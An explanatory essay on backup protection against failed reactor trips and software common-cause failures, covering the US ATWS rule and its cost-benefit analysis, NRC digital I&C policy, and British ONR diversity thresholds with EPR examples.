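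How well this works depends on the plant and on the age of its fuel. For reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, the task force assumed that half the time the effect of hotter water would be too weak to keep pressure below the limit of about 3,200 pounds per square inch, even if the turbine stopped and the feedwater started. For Westinghouse plants, which can relieve more pressure, it assumed the effect would be too weak 1 per cent of the time in transients that stop the turbine and 10 per cent of the time in others.

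Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants must also have a diverse scram system, a second set of electronics that cuts the power to the control rods. This system drops the same rods as the first, so it doesn't help if they jam.

Boiling water reactors need three things:

- Alternate rod injection is a separate set of valves and logic that releases the air pressure holding the scram valves shut, so that the rods go in.
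- The pumps that recirculate water through the core must stop automatically. With less flow, more of the water boils, and power drops from 100 to about 30 per cent within a minute or so.
- The standby liquid control system injects dissolved boron. It must be at least as effective as 86 gallons (about 325 litres) a minute of a specified solution in a reactor vessel of a specified size.

Alternate rod injection would not have helped at Browns Ferry, because the water would still have had nowhere to go. The NRC dealt with that fault by having owners modify the discharge piping. Of the three items, only the liquid system can shut the reactor down without the rods, and it is slow. The task force estimated that injection would take 13 minutes at the larger flow and 26 minutes at 43 gallons a minute, the typical flow at the time. The liquid system in a CANDU reactor has to act within seconds.

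At most existing plants an operator also has to start it. The NRC required automatic starting only for plants that got their construction permits after 26 July 1984 and for older plants that already had the feature built in.

### What the backup may share with the trip system

The backup must be diverse and independent, starting where a signal leaves the sensor. For the diverse scram, this requirement extends to the interruption of power to the rods. For the other automatic equipment that must be diverse, it extends to the final device, such as a valve or breaker.

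The staff's 1983 draft was stricter about sensors than the current rule. It allowed the backup to use sensors of the same design as the trip system's, and to draw on the same sensing lines, but not to share the sensors themselves. The staff reasoned that one electrical fault in a shared sensor could disable both the backup and a channel of the trip system. The current rule requires independence only from the sensor output onward, so the requirement doesn't cover the sensors.

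The draft guidance also covered the circuit breakers, since these had failed at Salem. An owner could not make the scram diverse just by buying the second breaker from another manufacturer, but could use the existing breakers to start the feedwater pumps. The logic needed a power supply independent of the trip system's, and the equipment had to work after a loss of offsite power.

Otherwise, the staff asked much less of the backup than of a main safety system. The backup did not need internal redundancy, because the trip system already had plenty. It did not have to withstand an earthquake, and it had to work only in the temperatures and humidity of an anticipated transient, "not for accidents". The staff justified this by the low probability that a transient, a failed trip and an earthquake would coincide.

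No one could reasonably credit backup equipment designed only for anticipated transients in a pipe break, because it may not survive the steam, no one has shown that it would act in time, and most of it performs functions that a pipe break does not require. An owner who wanted a full-scope backup would have to start over with different hardware.

The frequency argument is weaker for earthquakes because an earthquake can cause the loss of offsite power that starts the transient, so the two events are not independent. The remaining protection is the main trip system, which is required to withstand earthquakes and can reasonably be expected to do so usually.

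### How the NRC priced the risk

The task force compared each item's cost with the harm it would prevent. It assumed that a failed trip leading to an unacceptable plant state would melt the core and do $10 billion of harm, based on a collective radiation dose of 10 million man-rem valued at $1,000 per man-rem. It also assumed that a plant would run for 30 years, so an item's benefit was the reduction in the yearly frequency of such failures multiplied by $300 billion.

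The calculation for boiling water reactors shows how much credit the task force gave the backup. The unacceptable state was a temperature above 200°F (93°C) in the suppression pool, a large body of water that receives steam from the reactor when the steam cannot go elsewhere. In about 30 per cent of transients, valves cut the reactor off from its condenser and all the steam goes to the pool. With the old liquid system, the task force assumed that the pool would exceed the limit in every one of these transients if the trip failed. That gives 4.3 × 0.3 × 0.00003, or 3.9 in 100,000 reactor-years. In the other 70 per cent, the condenser takes some of the steam and the operators have about 17 minutes to act. The task force estimated 1.4 for these, bringing the total to 5.3 in 100,000 reactor-years.

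It then added alternate rod injection and the larger liquid system. The task force attributed two-thirds of trip failures to electrical faults and the rest to mechanical ones. Alternate rod injection removes the electrical failures, which cuts the frequency of failure to a third. The larger liquid system gives operators a chance in transients where they previously had none, but they must start it within two minutes, which the task force gave a 50 percent chance. They must also lower the water level to reduce power without uncovering the fuel, and later restore cooling. The new total was 1.2 in 100,000 reactor-years.

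By these figures, the rods stay out during a transient with the condenser cut off about 1.3 times in every 100,000 reactor-years, and 0.75 of those still end badly. So once both rod systems have failed in such a transient, the liquid system and its operators fail more often than they succeed. Their credit is therefore under one half, even though the transient is fully within the rule's scope. Under the CNSC's 15-minute rule, the operators would normally get no credit.

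The results for each maker are below, with frequencies per 100,000 reactor-years. Each line starts from the plant with the previous improvement already installed.

| Plants | Improvement | Frequency before | Frequency after | Benefit | Cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | Alternate rod injection and larger liquid system | 5.3 | 1.2 | $12.3m | $3.5m | 3.5 |
| General Electric, existing | Automatic liquid system | 1.2 | 0.26 | $2.8m | $22.5m | 0.13 |
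| General Electric, new | Automatic liquid system | 1.2 | 0.26 | $2.8m | $5.0m | 0.56 |
| Westinghouse | Separate turbine trip and feedwater start | 3.7 | 0.58 | $9.4m | $2.8m | 3.3 |
| Westinghouse | Diverse scram | 0.58 | 0.2 | $1.1m | $1.0m | 1.1 |
| Combustion Engineering, Babcock & Wilcox | Diverse scram, turbine trip and feedwater start | 8 | 2.2 | $17.4m | $5.5m | 3.2 |
| Combustion Engineering, Babcock & Wilcox | Larger relief valves | 2.2 | 0.72 | $4.4m | $10.0m | 0.44 |

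The NRC did not decide by these ratios alone. It required the automatic liquid system in new plants despite a ratio of 0.56, because it thought the containments of boiling water reactors were especially vulnerable. The diverse scram for Westinghouse plants had a ratio of 1.1, and the staff wanted it after Salem. But the 1981 proposals had not clearly included it, so the NRC deferred it to a separate proposal to allow for public comment. The current rule still requires a diverse scram only for the other two makers' plants, and not for Westinghouse plants such as Salem.

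The value of each backup also depends on which is installed first. The diverse scram looks like poor value at a Westinghouse plant partly because the separate feedwater start comes first and removes most of the risk from electrical faults. The NRC acknowledged in a footnote that installing the scram would significantly change the value of the feedwater equipment.

Most of the cost was for replacement power while plants were shut down, at $500,000 a day. The staff put the whole programme at about $525 million for 131 plants, operating or under construction, with about 30 per cent of this for designing, building and installing equipment. An accidental start of the liquid system would put boron into the reactor and stop the plant for an estimated ten days, which helps to explain why making the system automatic cost so much. These estimates came from the utilities, which had a reason to make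 them high.

The task force also set a goal of no more than one core melt from failed trips in 100,000 reactor-years. It estimated that, with the required equipment, General Electric plants would miss this goal slightly, and Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants would miss it by more than half. It treated the figure as a goal because meeting it might be costly.

### Who objected

Of the 40 comments on the 1981 proposals, 19 favoured no rule. Some of these commenters thought the risk was already low enough, and others wanted the matter handled as part of wider work on severe accidents. Another 11 preferred the utilities' version, and six leaned towards a plan by the NRC's then chairman, Joseph Hendrie, that centred on programmes to keep the trip system reliable. Only one commenter, a private citizen named S. L. Hiatt, favoured the staff's performance test. She called it the most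 stringent of the three, although she would have preferred specific hardware. Another citizen, M. I. Lewis, complained about the limits of the modelling and felt that the NRC was not fully addressing the problem.

The main technical dispute was over how often the trip system fails. The utilities thought the estimate of three in 100,000 was five to ten times too high. Every benefit in the table is proportional to that rate, so if the utilities were right, the benefit-to-cost ratio for General Electric plants would fall from 3.5 to between 0.35 and 0.7, and the equipment would not be worth its cost. At the rate the staff inferred from Salem, the ratio for the Westinghouse feedwater equipment would rise from 3.3 to about 22. There had been too few failures to measure the rate directly.

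The staff also doubted that its figure of 10 million man-rem fit every plant. It considered the figure reasonable for the oldest type of boiling water containment, which might fail before the core melted. But it thought releases from pressurized water reactors with large, dry containments could be much smaller, which would reduce the benefit for those plants.

So the staff was right to say that the ratios should be only one consideration. Its better argument was that the failures that dominated the estimates had come from common causes nobody had identified beforehand. Fixing the relay at Salem removes one such cause, but a diverse system also offers some protection against causes not yet found. The same argument supports diversity in the rods and their drives, where the only alternative is the liquid system, which an operator usually has to start.

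The NRC adopted Hendrie's idea only as advice, urging owners to set their own numerical target for the trip system and track its performance. Canada already had such a target. Minogue's paper mentions "considerable disagreement" between the NRC and industry about the right figure.

Raughley and Lanik later reviewed the rule for the NRC, comparing its results with the agency's expectations, and concluded that the rule had been effective in reducing the risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2001), which advises the NRC, had agreed with the general conclusions of their draft, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*.

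### Have Part 53 and the new revisions changed this?

The rule was still in the eCFR on 5 August 2026, so neither Part 53, the newer set of American licensing rules, nor the revisions completed by then had repealed it. Part 53's definition of expected events does not require a backup. More changes are likely, because in June the eCFR carried a notice that documents already published would modify Part 50, and the wholesale revision ordered in 2025 could also change the equipment list.

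The rule applies only to light-water-cooled plants. Most of the equipment it lists would make no sense in a reactor cooled by gas or liquid sodium, so the designer of such a reactor has to work out from scratch what happens when an expected disturbance occurs and the control rods fail to insert.

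## Must the backup to a digital protection system handle every accident?

At Salem in 1983, both trip breakers failed because they contained the same kind of relay. Software makes such failures harder to rule out, because every copy of a program is identical. Alvarado and Arndt (2019) trace this concern at the NRC to the 1980s, when American nuclear plants first installed microprocessor-based safety systems.

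In a 2016 review for the NRC, *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures*, Muhlheim and Wood distinguish a fault from its trigger. A fault can lie dormant in a program until a particular transient, input or operator action activates it. In a 1994 case, the designer of the logic that starts emergency equipment in sequence overlooked how it interacted with its test logic. The independent verifier missed this too, and the defect affected both of the plant's reactors. By the time of the review, 38 of about 100 operating American plants had reported actual or potential common-cause failures in digital systems. However, the systems had generally operated safely, and such failures seemed fairly infrequent.

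Digital equipment can also combine tasks that older plants handled in separate cabinets. If one platform trips the reactor and starts emergency cooling, a single defect could disable both functions. The 1984 rule covers only a failure to trip the reactor.

### How the list of events became complete

The NRC's first assessment of this kind, NUREG-0493 (1979), examined a proposed design called RESAR-414. According to Muhlheim and Wood, the staff divided the plant's instrumentation into three lines of defence: the control system, the trip system, and the system that starts emergency equipment. If the control system failed, the other two would protect the plant. If the trip system failed, the control system would prevent most situations that called for a trip, and emergency equipment would start in the most likely of the remaining situations.

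The staff did not claim this worked for every event. If the logic that starts emergency core cooling failed during a loss-of-coolant accident, neither of the other systems could compensate. For that accident, the staff looked to piping design and quality assurance instead of instrumentation.

In July 1993 the Commission went further in its reply to a staff paper, SECY-93-087. It required applicants to analyse each postulated common-mode failure (the older name for a common-cause failure) for each event in the accident analysis section of the plant's safety analysis report, and to show adequate diversity for every one of those events. The events include both anticipated transients and the rarer accidents that American regulators call postulated accidents. The policy appears in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), also known as NEI 20-07, a proposal from the industry's trade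 association, the Nuclear Energy Institute.

But the Commission also classed these software failures as beyond-design-basis events, so it wanted best-estimate analysis. The analysis had to cover every event, but the standard of proof was lower than in the main accident analysis.

The classification is debatable. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for reviewing these assessments, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. Yet the NRC places them in a class for sequences it considers very unlikely. Canada's regulator puts an event with a very uncertain frequency into the more frequent class, which has stricter limits. The American choice is easier to defend as a compromise. Requiring conservative analysis of every event with the protection software failed might have meant that applicants needed a second protection system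 nearly as capable as the first.

### What the applicant has to show

The 2024 position is the ninth revision. It is guidance, so an applicant may use another method but has to explain the differences and show that the alternative meets the regulations.

The first step is to determine how important the digital system is. A reactor trip system always needs a detailed assessment. Another system may not need one if its failure could neither affect safety functions nor put the plant in a state that operators could not reasonably handle.

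The analyst must then decide how far a failure could spread. Under NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 manual, the analyst does this by dividing the system into blocks, such as a computer or a local network. The analyst must be able to argue credibly that a failure inside a block would not spread to other equipment. If identical blocks appear in several channels, the analyst assumes they all fail together. Two programs on one computer do not easily count as separate blocks, because their separation depends on the operating system.

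With that failure assumed, the applicant goes through the events in the safety analysis one at a time. For each, the applicant has to show that something else detects the problem and keeps the consequences acceptable. The analysis doesn't need to add a second accident, such as a pipe break during a loss of offsite power.

A defect can also make equipment act when nothing is wrong. The NRC treats this as an initiating event itself, so the analyst does not combine it with another accident. The agency also warns that a partial response can be worse than none. If only one division of emergency cooling starts but the display shows success, operators may take longer to notice the failure than if nothing had started.

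### What may count as the backup

Whatever copes with the event needs a documented reason why the same defect is unlikely to disable it. Within that condition, the NRC accepts a wide range of backups:

- The backup may perform a different function from the one that failed, if that function keeps the plant within its limits.
- It may be ordinary equipment, outside the quality class of the main safety systems, if it is good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the event. Control systems in continuous use do not have to meet special quality standards. For equipment that normally stands idle, the applicant has to show that it will work.
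- It may be an operator, if the action is feasible, reliable and quick enough. The applicant has to demonstrate this through a human factors evaluation. The controls should connect to the plant downstream of anything that the defect could disable.

The guidance sets no minimum time before an analyst may credit an operator's action. Canada's 15-minute rule for control room actions would exclude some that an American applicant could try to justify.

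An applicant may also credit the backup equipment required by the 1984 rule, but must show that the equipment will respond to the particular event and survive its conditions, and that the defect in the new software could not also disable the equipment.

The applicant needs a way to handle every event, but no single backup has to handle them all. In a hypothetical plant, the control system might handle a rod withdrawal, the 1984 equipment a loss of feedwater, and an operator a slow leak. Canada's 1977 policy required more of the hardware, because each shutdown system had to perform its own list of tasks alone.

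Apart from this event-by-event analysis, the control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and a defect in the digital system must be unlikely to disable those displays and controls. In current light-water reactors, these functions include controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core and isolating the containment. An applicant may propose a different arrangement if it keeps the plant equally safe.

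### A lower standard of proof

The table compares ordinary accident analysis with best-estimate analysis of a software failure, based on the current guidance and the practices Muhlheim and Wood describe.

| | Ordinary accident analysis | Analysis with a software failure |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Anticipated transients and postulated accidents | The same events |
| Digital protection system | Works despite any single failure | Fails as the shared defect dictates |
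| Ordinary control systems | Get no credit for helping | May get credit, unless their failure started the event |
| Plant conditions | Unfavourable | Realistic |
| Set points of surviving trips | Unfavourable | Actual |

The backup that failed in the invented accident C might pass if the analysis assumes normal temperatures, actual set points and a working control system. An applicant may still choose conservative assumptions, which avoids arguments over what is realistic.

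The limits are also looser. For an anticipated transient combined with the software failure, the NRC allows a radiation release of up to 10 per cent of the plant's dose guideline values, and the reactor coolant boundary must remain intact. For a postulated accident, the release may reach the full guideline values, but both the coolant boundary and the containment must remain intact.

Criterion 26 ordinarily requires the rods to keep the fuel within its design limits during anticipated transients. The limit for these transients when the protection software has failed does not mention fuel damage, so some damage may be acceptable if the coolant boundary holds and the dose stays low.

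These limits are unclear in two ways. If the second set is read literally, a broken coolant pipe violates it before the analysis begins, because the coolant boundary has already failed. Presumably the limits on dose and containment are the ones that matter in that accident. The guidance also describes its best-estimate criteria as less conservative than those in the safety analysis report, but elsewhere calls for a credited backup to keep the plant within the report's criteria for the limiting events. An applicant with a borderline result would need to settle with the NRC which criteria apply.

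### A rod withdrawal in the US EPR

Muhlheim and Wood compare two analyses of the same event for the US EPR, a pressurized water reactor that Areva proposed for the American market. In this event, a fault in the automatic controls or an operator's mistake pulls control rods out of the core while the reactor is at power, so the chain reaction speeds up and power rises.

The ordinary accident analysis gives the control system no credit for reducing power. The second analysis assumes that a software failure has made the protection system ineffective, and it does give the control system that credit. Areva used the same computer codes for both analyses, apart from minor changes that included better heat transfer in the steam generators.

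Both analyses cover the same plant and the same event, but the control system is credited only in the one where the protection software has failed. The NRC accepts this because it considers a rod withdrawal combined with a software failure rare enough to analyze with realistic assumptions, not because the control system is more trustworthy in that case.

This credit depends on what caused the withdrawal, because under the rule in the table the analyst cannot credit a control system whose failure started the event. If the operator withdrew the rods by mistake, the whole control system may be available. If a fault in the rod controls caused the withdrawal, the analyst has to rely on whatever is separate from the fault.

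Areva analysed the other transients and accidents in the safety report in a similar way. It also considered a failure in a second digital system, the safety automation system. Its only important function was to control emergency feedwater flow, so Areva assessed its failure only in events that use emergency feedwater.

The operators of Callaway and Wolf Creek, two existing plants with analogue equipment they planned to replace, used a qualitative assessment instead. They reviewed every event in their safety reports, reasoned about which functions would remain, and concluded that at least two independent lines of defence were available for each event. The NRC has accepted both kinds of analysis.

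Muhlheim and Wood criticize the guidance of the time for allowing best-estimate calculations without requiring an estimate of their uncertainty. This is a serious gap when a result is close to the limit. Unlike a conservative result, which probably overstates the consequences, a best-estimate result of 0.95 might be too low, and without an uncertainty range a reviewer can't tell by how much.

### When a defect may be left out

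An applicant does not have to analyze the events if it can first rule out the common-cause failure. The NRC accepts three main ways to do this.

One option is to build enough diversity into the digital system itself. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone. The portions must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering or maintenance tools that could affect both. This resembles Canada's 1977 concession that a reactor with two suitably different shutdown systems did not need an analysis of a total failure to shut down.

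It is hard to say how much diversity is enough. NUREG/CR-7007, a study for the NRC, groups diversity strategies into three families: different technologies, different approaches within one technology, and different architectures within one technology. It also offers a way to score a design's diversity. Muhlheim and Wood recommended that the NRC endorse the study's strategies under certain conditions. The NRC now lists the study as useful background, but warns that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

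An applicant can also rule out a defect by testing, if the device is simple enough. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. A device with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 possible combinations and about 1.1 trillion sequences of two combinations, so complete testing is practical only for very small devices.

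For the US EPR, the NRC accepted a commitment to test all combinations in the modules that select which of several competing commands reaches a pump or valve. Muhlheim and Wood point out that even complete testing only compares a device with its specification. If the specification is wrong, the device can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in an accident.

The remaining option is to justify some other protective measure. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, which does not depend on the digital system's software and can put pumps, valves or rods into a safe state. The staff added this example at the Nuclear Energy Institute's suggestion. A timer can catch a program that stops responding, but probably not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

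For less important systems, an applicant may also use design quality, operating experience and a failure analysis to argue that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely, but this is not enough for a trip system.

The guidance also lets an applicant justify a weakness instead of correcting it. Its example is a large pipe rupture, where an applicant might argue that operators would detect a leak and act before the pipe broke completely. In 1979 the staff relied on the quality of the piping for a similar accident. If the NRC accepts such an argument, the event stays on the list, but the plant may have no backup that copes with the rupture itself.

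### Can a diverse backup make a plant less safe?

A backup adds equipment that can act by mistake. Muhlheim and Wood warn that designing for very unlikely events may make a plant more complex and increase the risk of unwanted actuations. Engineers must also keep the backup different from the protection system through years of modifications, and the backup may be of lower quality. If a separate actuation system causes extra transients, it directly adds to the plant's risk.

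In 2007 Maynard, a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, likewise said that too much diversity or defence in depth can sometimes make a plant so complicated that it is less safe.

The argument is plausible, but Muhlheim and Wood did not quantify the effect. They still concluded that concern about shared software defects was justified and that diversity remained the main protection against unanticipated hazards. Their objection is stronger against a backup that copies most of the main system's functions than against a simple one with few functions and set points far enough from normal operation that it seldom acts.

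In 2021, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that applicants no longer be required to use diversity and instead be allowed to use any measure they could show to be effective. An applicant would first assume that the digital system fails completely and estimate how much more often the core would be damaged. This increase would determine how much risk reduction the protective measures must provide. If the increase were too large, the applicant would have to change the design.

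The applicant then uses System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They map how controllers direct the plant, then look for situations where a command, or the lack of one, would be unsafe, such as a missing trip signal when pressure is high. They work out what could cause each unsafe case and score the measures that guard against it.

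This method may reveal mistakes that an event-by-event calculation would miss, especially where several functions interact. NuScale Power used it in designing the protection system for its small reactor. But it depends on analysts thinking of the causes, while a diverse backup may help even when nobody has thought of them.

The institute's method would also have replaced the analysis of each event with a calculation for the whole plant. The institute acknowledged that this did not fully conform to the 1993 policy and recommended changing the policy.

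### What the Commission changed in 2023

In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the Commission to change its 1993 policy, in a paper called SECY-22-0076. They proposed using risk information to decide how to treat digital failures in the most important systems, which could include not providing a diverse automatic backup. Advisers to the NRC called the proposal reasonable but asked the Commission to reaffirm that the unchanged parts of the policy still applied.

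The Commission approved the proposal with edits in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* allows an applicant to use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both. An applicant using best-estimate methods must still address every event in the accident analysis.

In the risk-informed approach, analysts estimate how much a software failure would add to the plant's total risk. In the basic calculation, they set the probability of the failure to 1 and compare the resulting risk with that of a plant in which the failure never happens. The NRC considers the failure not risk significant if it adds less than one core-damage accident in a million years and less than one large early release of radioactive material in ten million. Standard design and checking procedures are then sufficient.

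Suppose a software defect disables a function that a plant needs only in an accident expected once in 100,000 years. Other equipment prevents core damage in 19 out of 20 such accidents. The software failure then adds 0.5 core-damage accidents per million years, below the first threshold. If fewer than one in five of those core-damage accidents leads to a large early release, the failure also meets the second threshold, and the plant needs no diverse backup for that function.

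An exemption would be much harder to justify for a trip system. The 1983 task force counted about four transients a year that would be serious if the trip failed. If each would damage the core unless something else shut the reactor down, the other means of shutdown could fail no more than once in four million demands. The NRC applies its thresholds to the software failure as a whole, so the applicant has to add up the risk from every event the failure affects.

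If the failure is risk significant, the applicant can still try to show that other design measures are adequate, but larger risks require stronger justification. An applicant that cannot show this must provide a diverse means. In 1993 the Commission had required a diverse means whenever a postulated failure could disable a safety function.

### Why the NRC assumes that the software fails

The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* contains the staff's answers to the institute's 35 comments on the draft of the current guidance. The most consequential disagreement was over the assumed probability of 1, which the institute argued could distort the results when combined with cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as in fire analysis. It wanted to use justified best estimates in such cases.

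The staff replied that there was not enough experience to estimate the probability with confidence. Reviewers may accept a conservative value below 1 if the applicant justifies it. The staff also left open the use of best estimates if future experience supports them.

Muhlheim and Wood cite an estimate of one failure in 10,000 demands for software designed to the highest level of a common integrity scale. Using that figure in the trip example would allow the other means of shutdown to fail once in 400 demands instead of once in four million. An applicant might then avoid building a new backup because of a number that nobody has been able to verify. Setting the software's failure probability to 1 may greatly exaggerate the risk, but it gives the software no credit until evidence supports it.

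The institute also objected that the draft called for independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was "correct and complete". It noted that even the accidents in a safety report do not represent everything that could happen. The staff answered that nobody can ensure a design is completely free from common-cause failure, so an applicant who reduces diversity needs to justify confidence in the design. The final text changes the wording to "sufficiently correct and complete" and drops the mention of independent confirmation.

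The institute wanted the guidance to cover only safety systems and only failures that would cause a loss of safety function. The NRC staff refused both limits. The Commission's policy covers digital instrumentation and control in general, and for some designs the loss of a safety function may not be the only concern.

The Nuclear Energy Institute revised its method to fit the new policy. In July 2023 it produced *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2023), restructured to support a safety case, and then asked the NRC to review and endorse it. By March 2024 the institute had asked to withdraw the document and replace it (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2024).

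Demand for such methods will probably grow. Mirion Technologies (2026), which has a commercial interest in the matter, expects nearly every American reactor to need digital upgrades during its remaining life. In December 2025 the NRC issued *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1251* (2025) for comment. The draft is a proposed revision of Regulatory Guide 1.153, which covers criteria for safety systems. The wholesale revision of NRC regulations could also affect these requirements.

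Better evidence on how often digital systems fail could eventually change the NRC's position on probability. A study for the agency, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), still lists common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges in assessing these systems.

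## Can a backup be limited to frequent accidents, or to those that add most risk?

In Great Britain, the number of protective systems a nuclear plant needs against a fault depends largely on how often that fault is likely to happen. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two different protective systems for faults likely to occur more than once in 1,000 years. For rarer faults it usually accepts one, as long as it is very reliable.

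This is guidance, not a legal requirement like the American equipment list. British law sets goals, above all that operators reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". Inspectors judge whether a safety case meets these goals, using ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020) and a set of guides. One guide, *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), covers the faults that a plant must be designed to withstand. An operator may follow its own rules, but ONR will challenge any differences that matter for safety.

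### Why the threshold is once in 1,000 years

The reasoning, like the American case for leaving out rare accidents, depends on multiplying the frequency of a fault by the chance that the main protection fails when needed. At a high-hazard site, ONR typically does not expect design basis analysis when this combined frequency is below once in ten million years.

Suppose a reactor's main protection fails once in 10,000 demands, which ONR considers hard to prove. If a fault happens once in 50 years, the fault and the protection failure will happen together once in 500,000 years. That is 20 times as often as the cut-off of once in 10 million years, so the operator has to show that something else would cope. Even if the protection failed only once in 100,000 demands, the best figure ONR accepts for a simple system, the combination would be twice as frequent as the cut-off. But if a fault happens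 once in 20,000 years and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, the combination occurs once in 200 million years, and ONR would not expect a second line of protection.

A fault at exactly the threshold, once in 1,000 years, would coincide with the failure of a system that fails once in 10,000 demands once in ten million years, which is the cut-off. But ONR's broad range for the highest class of equipment also includes weaker systems, down to one failure in 1,000 demands. At that rate, a fault expected once in 2,000 years would coincide with a protection failure once in two million years, five times more often than the cut-off, yet the general rule would require only one line of protection. ONR wants operators to apply the threshold as a simple rule, without recalculating it for every fault, but encourages inspectors to use the arithmetic to test whether the rule gives sensible results.

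ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision for consultation, gives dose levels for the same frequency bands. The table combines these dose levels with the 2022 guidance on lines of protection.

| Expected frequency of the fault | Protection normally expected | Basic safety level for dose off site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | Two diverse lines for each safety function | 1 millisievert |
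| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | One highly reliable line | 10 millisieverts |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | One highly reliable line | 100 millisieverts |
| Rarer | Other analysis, and whatever measures are reasonably practicable | None in this scheme |

The British scope is wider than that of the American rule on failed trips. A fault expected once in 500 years calls for a second line in Britain, but it is too rare to count as an anticipated transient under the American rule. British inspectors also look for diversity in every safety function, including cooling and containment, while the American rule concentrates on failures of the rods to shut the reactor down.

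### What the second line may leave out

The second line can be of lower quality than the first. ONR accepts equipment for it from its second class, which it expects to fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. In the example of the fault that happens once in 50 years, a second line that fails once in 100 demands would reduce the frequency of the fault occurring and both lines failing to once in 50 million years, if the lines fail independently.

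The analyst does not usually have to assume another random component failure in the second line. The first line should already survive any single failure, so if it has failed completely, something worse than a single failure has happened, and ONR sees no reason to assume a further failure on top of that. The second line therefore needs less internal redundancy. But as far as reasonably practicable, it should work on a different principle from the first and not share power supplies, control systems, cooling or staff with it. The same flood or fire should not be able to disable both.

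The two lines need not be two complete sets of equipment. An operator can test the backup for shutdown while assuming that the main cooling and containment systems work, then test the backup for cooling while assuming that the main shutdown system works. But if the main systems share a power supply or control system, it may be right to assume that several fail together.

The limits can also be looser when the main protection has failed. ONR initially expects a frequent fault to breach no barrier and release no radioactivity if the main protection works. If that protection fails, the operator may be able to justify some fuel damage, provided that other barriers hold and nobody receives a significant dose. In the invented accident C, the result with the backup alone is 1.3 times the limit. If C were a frequent fault, the operator would have to improve the backup or justify a different limit.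 If C happened less than once in 1,000 years, the safety case would normally need no result for the backup.

### A small leak in the UK EPR

AREVA NP and EDF's *Adequacy of the UK EPR design regarding functional diversity* (2012), a safety report chapter of more than 300 pages, applies this approach to a whole reactor, the British version of the EPR. The companies list the events expected more than once in 1,000 reactor-years. For each event, they assume one function at a time is unavailable and look for a different function that does the same job. They then compare similar events and run calculations for the most demanding cases.

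One of the events is a small break in the cooling circuit, of less than 20 square centimetres. Its estimated frequency is about six in 10,000 reactor-years, just below the threshold. AREVA NP and EDF included it anyway to check for a cliff edge, where a small change in an assumption makes the outcome much worse.

After the break, the plant has to stop the chain reaction and replace the lost water. The medium-pressure pumps cannot inject until the pressure falls, so the plant first releases steam from the steam generators, which cools the reactor. The table shows what takes over after each assumed failure.

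| Task | First line | Assumed failure | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction | Protection system drops the rods when pressure falls in the pressurizer | The protection system's digital platform fails | A separate automation system drops the rods on low pressure in a pipe leaving the reactor |
| Stop the chain reaction | As above | The rods jam | The protection system starts high-pressure injection of concentrated boron |
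| Replace the water | Automatic steam release, then medium-pressure pumps | The medium-pressure pumps fail | Further cooling, then low-pressure pumps |
| Replace the water | As above | The automatic steam release fails | Operators open the steam relief valves by hand |
| Replace the water | As above | All four steam relief trains fail | Operators cool the core by injecting water and letting it escape through valves |

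The digital platform that normally drops the rods also sends the signal that starts the boron injection, so the boron covers jammed rods but not a failed platform. The automation system covers a failed platform, but neither backup covers both failures at once. Leaving out that combination is reasonable if the failures are independent, because each should already be rare.

Operators are the second line in two of the five cases. ONR says analysts commonly give no credit for control room actions in the first 30 minutes, twice the Canadian figure, or for actions elsewhere in the plant in the first hour. The British design assessment did not include the detailed procedures for the last case in the table, so AREVA NP and EDF had to assume when the operators would act. In the 2012 edition, they also added a specific analysis of a small break with failed steam relief.

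They aimed first to meet ONR's dose targets. With one function assumed lost, each event also had to meet at least the technical criteria for the plant's rarer accident classes. They used unfavourable values for the important parameters, including the protection system's set points. This is stricter than the American practice, which allows realistic analysis when the protection software has failed.

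They were more lenient about maintenance and did not assume that any equipment was out of service for preventive work. ONR's current guide is more cautious and warns that the lack of a limit on how long backup equipment may be unavailable could undermine claims of diversity. For example, an operator who takes credit for the boron system during a small break needs to control when technicians can take it out of service.

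For shutdown, the small break was the most demanding event of its type. At first, it loses about 100 kilograms of water a second, compared with about 25 for a ruptured steam generator tube and 20 for a fault in the system that controls coolant volume. Operators cannot isolate the break, so the core needs more boron and is more likely to be uncovered. AREVA NP and EDF therefore selected two cases to analyze in detail, one with jammed rods and the other with a failed digital platform. They did not need a similar calculation for the loss of protection against overcooling, because extra cooling helps in a small break.

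So an event that the threshold would have excluded became the limiting case for its group. This is a good reason to examine events just outside a threshold, particularly when their estimated frequency is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

### Choosing the backup's functions by risk

A designer can use a probabilistic model to estimate how often each event would lead to core damage, then give the backup the functions that most reduce the total frequency of such damage. Some common faults are harmless because the plant has many other ways of coping with them, so a fault's frequency alone does not show how much a backup would help.

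In *PSA Application in the Diverse Actuation System Design*, Zhan and Zhang (2016) tried this for the AP1000, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor. Its diverse actuation system is a backup that doesn't use software. It can trip the reactor and start emergency equipment if the main digital systems fail.

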